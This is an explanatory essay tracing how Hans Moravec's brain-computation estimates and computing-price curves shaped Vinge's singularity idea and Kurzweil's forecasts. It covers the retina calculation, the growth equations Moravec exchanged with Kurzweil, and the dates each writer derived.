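# Hans Moravec's influence on Kurzweil, Vinge and singularity forecasting

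## How did Moravec turn computing trends into a date for human-level machines?

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist. He wrote his Stanford doctorate on a camera-equipped cart that a computer steered through obstacle courses, and joined Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1980. From the mid-1970s he published forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence. Three writers who brought such ideas to a wide readership later used his work: the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who named the "technological singularity"; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about superintelligence.

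Moravec's argument has three steps. First, progress in AI depends mostly on how much computing power researchers can afford. Second, comparing a piece of the brain with a program that does the same job gives a rough figure for the computing power of the whole brain. Third, the price of computing has fallen so regularly that one can extend the trend to estimate when a machine of that power will become cheap. He measured power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. His trend is related to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, though people often use that term loosely for the doubling of computing speed per dollar. The resulting date is for hardware parity, when a computer's raw speed equals the estimated speed of a human brain, but such a computer would still need the right programs.

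### Computing power as the brake on AI

Moravec reached the first step by working with his own slow programs. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) describes his vision program at Stanford in the 1970s, which needed several minutes of computing for each camera frame. Testing one change could take hours. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy jokingly put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

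Twenty years later Moravec had made this into a history of the whole field. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the nervous system of an insect. They stayed there because shrinking budgets cancelled out the gains in efficiency. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, he traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years after that. Around 1990 the price of AI's machines stopped falling, and the power available to a single program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years programs became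 able to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Chess programs had improved all along, because computer companies kept lending their best machines to chess programmers.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged this reasoning in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), asking whose computing power was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Hanson also pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed to be limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on those to follow hardware.

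Moravec answered with a toy model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a supercomputer each get it in year 14. But he added that ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. He thus conceded part of the claim, since the number of people experimenting also becomes a limit. He still held that "under current circumstances" computing power set the pace of progress. His history supports this well for vision and chess, where programs visibly improved with faster machines, but offers little evidence about common-sense reasoning.

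### From a retina to a brain

The 1976 essay, which Moravec revised in 1978, contains two estimates of how far the PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day, fell short of a person. One is based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he assumed the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. These figures imply that the visual system performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel picture. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation. The shortfall is a factor of 1.6 million, which he reduced about tenfold because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

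Moravec's other estimate treated the brain's 40 billion neurons as switches, each either firing or not and able to change every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, which he rounded to the equivalent of a million PDP-10s. A PDP-10 ran at a little under 1 MIPS, so the brain was equivalent to about 1 million MIPS.

For *Mind Children* (1988), his first book, he dropped the switch-counting and kept the approach through vision, now with the retina as the sample. This is a functional estimate: it asks how much computing reproduces what a piece of neural tissue does, and scales up from there. The retina suited him because biologists understood it unusually well and because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. It has about 100 million neurons, but its output leaves through a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports whether there is an edge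 or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina refreshes these reports about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. So:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain, but he changed the ratio he used. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. *The Universal Robot* (1991) expressed the same figure as ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In the 1998 paper he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. The retina calculation was the same in 1988 and 1998,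 so the tenfold rise came entirely from the change of ratio. Even the new ratio is rough, since a patch one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, slightly more than he allowed the retina, would be one thirty-thousandth of the brain.

Moravec looked to chess for outside support for his brain estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain the near-even match. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. One third or one three-hundredth would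 have sounded about as plausible, and the same match would then have supported brain estimates anywhere from 10 million to a billion MIPS.

Moravec used memory as another check on his estimate that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits that ratio, though the one byte is a guess.

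The main weakness of Moravec's estimate is its use of the retina as a benchmark. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom, objected in the peer commentary that the retina is flat, stereotyped and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute a good deal more. Sandberg instead multiplied the brain's units by their links and by the signals each link carries per second, and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Sandberg also concluded that Moravec's figure was too small because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but a smaller ratio would make the figure too large. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had found the same gap earlier, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), which estimated 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second from the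 retina, in line with *Mind Children*, and about 10^16 from counting synapses. In both comparisons, the retina method gives the lower number, by a factor of a hundred or more.

Moravec granted that the retina is "untypical" and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He thought relying on the retina could make his estimate of the brain's computing power too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, or may have missed better designs that the rest of the brain could use. He rejected counting signals, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

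His fullest reply came in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), an essay for the website Edge. He explained that the figure of 100 million MIPS assumes programs that imitate the brain at the scale of an edge detector, where a few hundred thousand calculations a second do the work of a few hundred neurons. Imitating each neuron separately would take more computing power, "maybe a lot", but programmers could copy the wiring without understanding it and wouldn't have to search for efficient algorithms. His figure comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he concedes in the 1998 paper is probably too few to simulate a real one. In effect, 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to match a brain once somebody has found very good programs for everything it does.

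### From the price of computing to a year

In each of his three main forecasts, Moravec gave one date for an expensive machine and a later date for a cheap one, and the two dates are easy to confuse.

| Work | Brain estimate | Expensive machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 essay | about 1 million MIPS | about $1 million, in ten years | pocket-calculator price, 15 years after that |
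| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 million MIPS | $10 million supercomputer, before 2010 | $1,000 personal computer, by 2030 |
| 1998 paper and *Robot* | 100 million MIPS | supercomputer, about 2008 | $1,000 machine, in the 2020s |

Moravec based the date he gave in 1976 on the price of transistors, which had dropped tenfold every five years. He expected mass-market microprocessors to speed up the decline, with prices falling a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five. At the time, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them, and in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million. Ten years later, the best supercomputers were still about a thousandfold short of that.

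In *Mind Children* (1988), he moved to a much longer record, starting around 1900, decades before the first chip. Brad Leithauser's *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), quoted the book's claim of "a trillionfold increase" since the beginning of the century in the computation a dollar buys, measured from Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator. At the pace Moravec gave in 1991, a thousandfold every twenty years, such an increase would take eighty years, which fits that record. A review on Street Tech also reports the $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and the publisher's description, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, puts human equivalence within forty years. In 2004 Moravec misremembered the 1988 forecast slightly, as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030.

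Extending the curve was not new even then. McCarthy refereed the manuscript for Harvard University Press, and in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) called the projections of computer speed "rather well known material". In private notes, McCarthy more bluntly called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate". If Moravec had an original idea here, it was probably the estimate of the brain's computing power and its comparison with the price curve.

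The best-known version of the chart is in *Robot*. It plots the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 machines between 1900 and 1997. Moravec noted beside *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) that students in a 1994 New York University class supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so growth at a steady percentage would form a straight line, but Moravec's points bend upward. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, doubling about every four years. From 1940 to 1980 the gain was a millionfold, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s. The early part of the bend is open to dispute, since AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports small and ambiguous growth before the 1940s.

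Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain had risen tenfold since 1988, which should have delayed his forecast by several years. But computing prices had fallen faster than he predicted, so he still expected a cheap machine with that much power by about 2030.

The date depends on the doubling time. An AI program could use 500 MIPS in 1998, roughly what a $1,600 Apple laptop delivered a year later. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there requires a 200,000-fold increase, or about 17.6 doublings. These would end near 2016 if each took 12 months, near 2024 at 18 months, and near 2033 at 24 months. Moravec's forecast of "the 2020s" left some slack, because the slower pace of the 1980s would have been enough to meet it.

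Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change the date less than one might expect. If the estimate is ten times too low, the machine needs 3.3 more doublings, which take five years at 18 months each. Even Sandberg's 10 billion MIPS only moves the date from 2024 to about 2034. This is why Moravec could accept such a rough figure for the brain, and also why a slowdown in the price trend would affect the forecast so much.

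These years are predictions of when the hardware will exist, and thinking machines could come later. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Moravec expected robots with 100 million MIPS to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He expected home computers to reach the same power about twenty years earlier. He allowed those decades for robots to progress from the mental level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, with paying customers deciding which designs survived.

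## What did Vinge take from Moravec, and what did Moravec add to the singularity idea?

Moravec used his curves to predict when human-level machines would arrive, while Vinge was more interested in how the pace of progress would change afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He argued that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He called this a technological singularity, a point beyond which people have to give up their models of the world because "a new reality rules".

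### Vinge's idea before *Mind Children*

The core of the argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Anders Sandberg, who criticized Moravec in the 1998 peer commentary, treats Vinge's argument as a restatement of Good's in his later review, *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

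Vinge had also been writing about superhuman minds since the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, a decade before Moravec's first forecast. Vinge (2005) recalled in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that its hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence in an experiment. His novella *True Names* (1981) is more relevant to hardware. He cited it in the 1993 essay for a possibility he thought far-fetched, that a machine weaker than a brain could run a human-equivalent mind if one accepted a mind that was "literally slow". In January 1983 he published a one-page column in *Omni*, which he listed in 1993 among the works that had spread recognition of the coming upheaval.

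By 1986 Vinge had used the word "Singularity" in a novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, and predicted that the event would come soon. The story sets it in the 2200s, but in an afterword quoted in Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), Vinge apologised for the "snail's pace" and told readers that, without a general war, they would live through the Singularity themselves. Moravec's *Mind Children* came out in 1988. He had been writing forecasts since the mid-1970s, so the dates alone don't rule out an earlier influence on Vinge's work of the 1980s. But *Mind Children* is the only work by Moravec in Vinge's 1993 reference list.

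### What Vinge cited Moravec for

Vinge cited *Mind Children* twice. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Citing Moravec's book, he wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades", and he based his thirty-year forecast "largely on this trend". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

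The better-known magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which Vinge adapted for the *Whole Earth Review*, does not show this debt. Its sentence about the hardware curve has no reference, and the forecast is simply "based on this trend". The article mentions Moravec only for his estimate of how far computers were from matching the brain. Moravec later put this version on his own website, among the pages for his book *Robot*.

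Vinge also cited Moravec for that estimate, which probably matters more than the curve, since the curve was already well known and gives no date without a target. He introduced the estimate while discussing whether the singularity might never happen. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a three-day workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue, but they argued about the brain's raw computing power. According to Vinge, most of them accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain.

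Ten to forty years from 1992 is 2002 to 2032. That range includes all of Vinge's window and both dates in *Mind Children*, which are before 2010 for the supercomputer and by 2030 for the personal computer. This suggests that Vinge built his window around Moravec's dates, but Vinge showed no calculation, so this is a guess.

Two minorities at the workshop disagreed with the estimate. One held that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or fifteen years at 18 months each, so their date differed little from the majority's. The other minority conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, perhaps in the protein scaffolding inside the cell. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak.

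Vinge had heard about the workshop from Kurt Thearling and gave no head count, so "majority" may be only an impression. Those who agreed with Moravec's figure had probably read his book, so their agreement adds little independent support for it.

Vinge thought the singularity might never come if the pessimists about neurons were right. By Moravec's reckoning, a factor of ten billion is only about 33 doublings, which would put parity near 2042, but Vinge expected the curve itself to fail. Chips were becoming so complex that engineers needed more and more automation to design them. If machines never became clever enough to take over that work, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The result would be very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up", which he described as a golden age and also an end of progress. Vinge therefore thought the trend depended on smarter designers,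 while Moravec's extrapolation has it continuing regardless.

Vinge seems to have been less worried about this two years later. According to Broderick, he told computer scientists in San Diego in February 1995 that long-lived trends are made up of overlapping technologies, each of which levels off while another takes over, and that he expected computing to keep improving for three more decades. If human thought needed machines only a hundred or a thousand times better than those of 1995, they would arrive between 2005 and 2030. If the brain computed inside its cells, with a million times as much power, human-level AI would simply take longer.

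Moravec's numbers don't resolve a problem with Vinge's 1993 forecast of a singularity by 2030. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", and concluded that self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware might not even match a brain until 2032, the forecast looks too early, at least for a singularity through AI. Needing a hundred times the power of a brain would add another ten years at 18 months per doubling. The date is more plausible for Vinge's other routes. He thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, and it doesn't require hardware that matches a brain.

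### Moravec's equations

Vinge's essay contains no mathematics. Moravec supplied some in February 1999, in a short note and in letters to Kurzweil. Kurzweil had already cited work on the singularity by then. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published at the beginning of 1999, lists Vinge's *Whole Earth Review* article in its suggested readings, along with *Mind Children* and the Thinking Machines workshop, and links to a web discussion of "Vinge's View of the Singularity". The reading list does not show how much Kurzweil had thought about the idea, but Moravec demonstrably gave him a mathematical version of it.

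Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses two quantities: W, the world's knowledge, and V, the speed of computers. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed by a fixed factor:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. He had in mind innovations that work independently. A better sorting algorithm might halve the work, a simpler processor design might double what the same number of logic gates can do, and a new kind of circuit might double the number of gates in a given space. Together these would make the computer eight times as fast.

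What happens next depends on who produces the knowledge. Suppose a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers. Then knowledge grows at a constant rate:

dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t)

This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, as in Moore's law. Now suppose that computers do all the work, and that they produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed:

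dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Dividing both sides by exp(W) and integrating gives −exp(−W) = t, if one sets the clock so that the constant of integration is zero. Rearranging gives exp(W) = −1/t, and therefore:

V = −1/t

Time is negative here and rises to zero. The speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01. Each tenfold gain takes a tenth as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the speed becomes infinite at t = 0, which is a mathematical singularity.

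Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, which has the solution V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). The curve is almost the same as Moore's law long before t = 0 and almost the same as −1/t near t = 0. In this model, decades of ordinary-looking progress can end in runaway growth without any new cause.

Kurzweil had a more cautious model. As he recounted in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he assumed that computing speed (V) grows only in proportion to knowledge (W), so V = W, ignoring constants. When computers produce the knowledge, dW/dt = W, and growth stays exponential. Moravec objected that this was too pessimistic because innovations multiply one another. Kurzweil thought the alternative, V = exp(W), was too optimistic, and they eventually agreed that both criticisms were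 right. Moravec conceded that much new knowledge "steps on the toes of other knowledge", making it obsolete or less effective. Searching a growing store of knowledge may also take more and more computing.

Kurzweil got faster growth by assuming that spending on computers also rises exponentially. This produces double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. (His printed formula is slightly wrong, because it simplifies to an exponential of t squared, which grows more slowly than his assumptions imply.) Sandberg asked why spending should rise independently of knowledge. If knowledge made the economy richer, and it then bought more computers, that feedback would bring the infinity back.

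Moravec had noticed much the same thing while trying to weaken his assumption. W still became infinite in a finite time when he replaced exp(W) with the exponential of the square root of W, and even when he used V = W². Kurzweil's own assumption about the speed of each computer is enough to give V = W² if the number of computers grows in the same way. With people still contributing, dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. The threshold for reaching infinity in a finite time had to lie between V = W and V = W², but in 1999 he could not find it.

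He found it in October 2003. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, follows a single quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to a power slightly above 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, an exponent of 1.1 means n = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 means n = 100. If x at first doubles every 18 months, these times are about 2, 22 and 216 years. The infinity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1 and the curve is an ordinary exponential.

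Kurzweil wanted something between the two. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify any exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. But he thought he could justify a logarithm. If a network doubles in size, he reasoned, it serves twice as many people, while its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Among the equations that Moravec worked out, the one that fits this reasoning is:

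dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is a double exponential, which grows enormously fast but stays finite at every moment. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the infinity back. Kurzweil's argument for using a plain logarithm is thin. The value of a network to its users is not obviously the same as the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge, and small changes in the assumption determine whether growth becomes infinite.

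### Why the data cannot settle it

The record of computer prices might help us choose between these equations, because they predict different doubling times. In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion in every period and never reaches zero, whereas with Moravec's exponents above 1, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the infinity. The table compares the doubling times Moravec read off his chart with one curve of each kind, both starting at four years in 1920.

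| Period | Moravec's chart | Doubling time halves every 40 years | Doubling time reaches zero in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1940–1980 | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1980s | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| late 1990s | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Both curves fit about equally well, given how rough the early figures are. Computing did not become infinite in 2025, but nobody could have ruled that out from the prices between 1900 and 1997. The equations differ mainly near the end, where there are no data yet. Kurzweil therefore rejected faster growth because he thought infinite information was too unlikely, not because the data contradicted it.

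None of the three correspondents made the singularity depend on a literal infinity. Moravec said his equations rested on "maximal simplifying assumptions". Kurzweil told More that he assumed the formulas stop just before the result becomes infinite, and he expected a change profound enough to alter human identity either way. Vinge wrote in 2005 that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He compared it to singularities in physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

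Sandberg makes a similar comparison with theories of gravity, whose equations also produce infinities. Physicists keep the theories and take the infinities as a sign of where they stop applying. On that reading, Moravec's model of progress fails at t = 0, where it blows up, and something he left out takes over. His equations therefore can't be used to predict what happens at that point. This is close to what Vinge meant in 1993 by a point where people must discard their models.

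### Moravec's place in the early debate

The equations don't determine how long the transition would take in practice, and in his 2005 talk Vinge sorted other writers by their answers. A "soft takeoff" takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. A "hard takeoff" takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". He listed Moravec's *Robot* under soft takeoff, along with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. Moravec fits there because he expected robots to take decades to reach human level. Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to a natural disaster. He referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec for reasons to be hopeful about a soft one.

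Max More is a philosopher and a leading advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he named Moravec among the influences on his own thinking, along with Daniel Dennett, Richard Dawkins, Marvin Minsky and Vinge. More then distinguished three meanings of "singularity" and called one of them "Moravec's Singularity", in which superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and the machines leave people behind in "a runaway acceleration".

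That sounds more like a hard takeoff than a soft one. The two descriptions are compatible if More meant what happens after machines reach human level and Vinge meant the long approach to it. More expected a slower "surge" in which people would change along with their machines, most likely around the middle of the century. He accepted that computers would probably match the brain's hardware by about 2030, but remained "to be convinced" that superhuman intelligence would follow at once.

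## What did Kurzweil take from Moravec, and what was his own?

Ray Kurzweil, known for his work on reading machines, speech recognition and music synthesizers, had just published his own forecast when Moravec sent him equations in February 1999. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by about 2020. Like Moravec, he combined a curve of computing prices with an estimate of the brain's computing power. He based the curve on many sources, including Moravec's data. He used a different method to estimate the brain's power, and did not use Moravec's retina calculation until 2005.

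### The chart of 49 machines

In chapter 1 of the 1999 book, Kurzweil plotted 49 computing machines from 1900 to 1998. He converted the time each one needed for an addition into calculations per second, then worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in 1998 dollars. Five of the machines are mechanical, three use relays, eleven use vacuum tubes, twelve use separate transistors and eighteen use integrated circuits. He then fitted a curve that could bend several times. On a logarithmic scale it came out almost straight, with a slight upward bend.

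Kurzweil's chart is the same kind as Moravec's, with about a third as many machines. The doubling times are similar too. Kurzweil gave three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966 and one year for the late 1990s, while Moravec's figures start at four years and also end at one.

Kurzweil wrote that several people had noticed the trend in the 1980s, and named Moravec, David Waltz of the Japanese electronics company NEC, and himself. In a note he cited *Mind Children* (1988), an interview with Waltz on an educational website, and his own book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he dated to 1990 (in 2005 he gave 1989). Moravec's book is therefore the earliest dated publication of the three, by a year or two. The web interview must date from the 1990s, so it is at best a later recollection.

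Kurzweil may still have noticed the trend independently. In 1986, John McCarthy had called such projections well known, and anyone with a table of old computer prices could have plotted the trend. But none of the works Kurzweil cited shows that he or Waltz had seen it before *Mind Children* came out.

Kurzweil's 1999 chart drew partly on Moravec's work. Kurzweil listed 21 sources for it, mostly computer museums, histories and company web pages. Two are by Moravec, *Mind Children* and a list of processors he had put online, apparently for the third chapter of *Robot*. Kurzweil did not match figures to sources, so the book doesn't show how many of the 49 points depend on Moravec's data. Kurzweil also made choices of his own. For example, his earliest point is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. Kurzweil dated it to 1900, when he judged that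 its technology had become feasible.

In chapter 2 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) printed Moravec's chart after his own, calling it "similar" and its computers "different but overlapping". He showed Moravec's chart again in a talk the next year. In another talk, Kurzweil (2007) described its machines as "different computers" with "the same progression". The 2005 wording is more accurate. The two charts share machines, and Kurzweil had used Moravec's list as a source, so the charts' agreement is weaker confirmation than his audience may have thought.

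### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil mainly added a reason to expect the curve to continue. In 1999 chip makers were confident they could keep shrinking transistors for another fifteen to twenty years. After that, he pointed out, the insulating layers would be only a few atoms thick and the method would stop working. He divided the century's computing technology into five "paradigms": mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each had arrived as the one before it reached its limits, so he expected a sixth to replace the flat chip. His candidates included circuits stacked in three dimensions, carbon nanotubes, and computing with light or DNA.

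In a later talk, Kurzweil (2006) argued that a successor tends to be ready because the approaching limit of one technology pushes researchers to develop the next. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and designers then brought transistors, which already had a small market in radios, over to computers. This is plausible, but there had been only four such transitions, and they don't guarantee a fifth. The idea was also not only Kurzweil's, since Vinge had told an audience in 1995 that long-lived trends consist of overlapping technologies.

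Kurzweil's own contribution seems to be how far he generalised. In the 1999 book he proposed a "law of accelerating returns" for every evolutionary process, under which the time between important events gets exponentially shorter as order increases exponentially. He applied this first to living things, then to technology, which he regarded as a continuation of biological evolution, and then to computing. He thus treated Moore's law as one short episode in a much longer acceleration. By 2005 he was charting the same pattern in memory chips, DNA sequencing and the internet, and estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every ten years.

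The law's mechanism is that each stage supplies better tools for building the next. That makes sense for computing, where engineers design new chips on existing computers. The general law is much harder to test, because the result depends on which events one considers important. In a note to the 2005 book, Kurzweil cited Theodore Modis, who tried to get around this by combining thirteen lists of milestones, 203 events in all, into 28 clusters. Modis acknowledged that it might be wrong to treat all the events as equally important. Pooling the lists also doesn't remove a bias that their compilers share, and most people know far more about the recent past than the distant past.

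### Two ways to the same brain estimate

In chapter 6 of the 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

This is 200 times Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil called it "a conservatively high estimate" and added that other estimates were lower by one to three orders of magnitude. He did not name those estimates, but Moravec's figures of 10^13 in 1988 and 10^14 in 1998 are roughly in that range. Moravec had rejected counting signals, so on this point Kurzweil was closer to Moravec's critic Anders Sandberg.

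Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, so computers would need almost eight more doublings to reach it. Yet his date for a $1,000 machine, 2020, was as early as Moravec's or earlier, partly because he started from specialised chips for neural networks. In 1997, $2,000 worth of these chips performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second, and 23 yearly doublings bring that to the brain's level in 2020. A $1,000 machine would take another year. For an ordinary personal computer, Kurzweil started from 150 million calculations per second in 1998 and allowed 27 doublings, which gave 2025.

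The other reason is that he assumed a doubling every twelve months from then on. If the doubling took 18 months, the pace Moravec gave for the 1980s, the ordinary computer would reach the same level around 2038.

By 2005 Kurzweil had changed his argument. He opened the section on brain capacity in chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near* with a long quotation from Moravec's 1998 paper, and then presented three estimates, with Moravec's first:

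| Basis | Cost of the sample | Scaling | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina analysis | 1,000 MIPS | brain 75,000 times as heavy | about 10^14 |
| Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds | 10^11 calculations per second | at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | about 10^14 |
| University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum | 10^8 calculations per second | 10,000 neurons out of 100 billion | about 10^15 |

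Kurzweil adjusted Moravec's calculation slightly. He counted only the fifth of the retina that processes images, which weighs about 0.02 grams, and scaled up by weight, whereas Moravec had used volume. He got 7.5 × 10^13 and rounded it up to Moravec's number.

Kurzweil thought the agreement between the three estimates supported the whole approach. Watts's estimate is the best support for Moravec's, since it applies the same kind of reasoning to a different sense. The cerebellum estimate is a different kind of calculation because, as Kurzweil explained in chapter 4, the Texas group built its model from more than ten thousand individually simulated neurons with 300,000 connections. The estimate is therefore of the computation needed to imitate cells, which may be why it is ten times as high.

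None of the three gives the figure Kurzweil adopted. He chose 10^16 as "more conservative" because brain research was still at an early stage. This was half his 1999 figure. Later in the chapter, he used the connection count again to estimate what it would take to copy a particular person's mind. He calculated that 10^14 connections, each resetting every five milliseconds, make about 10^16 transactions per second. He allowed a thousand calculations for each transaction, which gave an upper limit of 10^19. Kurzweil therefore adopted Moravec's method and cited him for it, but hardly changed his own number.

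### How the dates depend on the upward bend

Like Moravec, Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain estimate matter little. If his figure was a thousand times too low, he wrote in 2005, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so eight years is possible only if each doubling takes less than ten months. For larger errors he assumed still shorter doubling times, as a comparison with steady growth shows:

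| Brain estimate too low by | Delay according to Kurzweil | At a steady 12 months per doubling | At a steady 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| a million | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| a billion | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years |

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, relies on the same assumption. He put the computing power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, from ten billion people at 10^16 each. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, or about 10^20 with specialised chips and the idle time of computers on the internet, and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. A year's worldwide spending on computers, about a trillion dollars, would then buy a billion times the power of all human brains, and he defined the singularity by that threshold.

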